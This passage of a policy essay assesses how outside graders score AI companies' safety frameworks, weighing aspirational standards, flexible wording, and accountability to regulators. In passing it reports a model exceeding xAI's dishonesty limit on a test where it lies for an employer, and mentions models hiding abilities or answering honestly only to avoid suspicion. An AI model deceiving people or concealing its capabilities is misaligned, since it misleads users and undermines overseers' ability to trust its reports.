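An aspirational standard is useful for finding gaps, but it is a poor basis for calling a company's work inadequate. SaferAI's public comments sometimes fail to distinguish between the two. Campos told Semafor that writing plans down was a big step for many companies, but that many plans were "still far from what experts consider to be adequate". To support that claim with a score of 34% on an aspirational scale, SaferAI would also need to say which criteria a framework must meet to be adequate today.

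Standards from older industries might also be the wrong ones for AI. Stelling and colleagues concede that managing AI risks may require methods that don't exist yet. A company could copy a bank's risk committees and raise its score while making no progress on detecting a model that hides its abilities. GovAI's credibility criterion avoids this problem because graders judge whether a framework would keep risks acceptable. But they would probably disagree about that far more often than about whether a committee exists.

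### Learning or accountability

Whether a low score is bad also depends on what frameworks are for. If companies use them mainly to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, flexibility is a merit. A company may not know which test it will need next year, so when SaferAI marks down wording like "may", it could be penalizing the company for honestly admitting this.

If frameworks exist to hold companies accountable, flexibility is mostly a problem, because outsiders can't enforce a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks suit experimentation better than accountability, but don't take a position on which purpose is right.

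xAI's limit on dishonesty offers some support for both views. The limit was firm and numerical, so an outsider could quickly see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it. But it was also a poor measure of the danger it was supposed to control. In one MASK test, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and has to say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that lies to please its employer in this way isn't necessarily one that would pursue its own goals, and a model with its own goals might answer honestly to avoid suspicion.

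A better framework would have let xAI correct the mistake rather than ignore it, by replacing the limit before releasing the model and explaining why the old one didn't suit a coding assistant. A company can commit firmly to the current version of its framework and still revise it when it learns something. This weakens the case for vague wording, because a company can keep most of the flexibility it needs by changing its commitments openly.

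Accountability probably deserves more weight now than it did in 2023, because California and the EU rely on frameworks to regulate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance documents, so graders could judge those mainly on whether outsiders can check them, and give the companies' voluntary frameworks more credit for reporting failed methods and explaining changes. This would work only if the compliance documents contained demanding commitments. Otherwise, companies could call their ambitious promises experimental and leave regulators with little to enforce.
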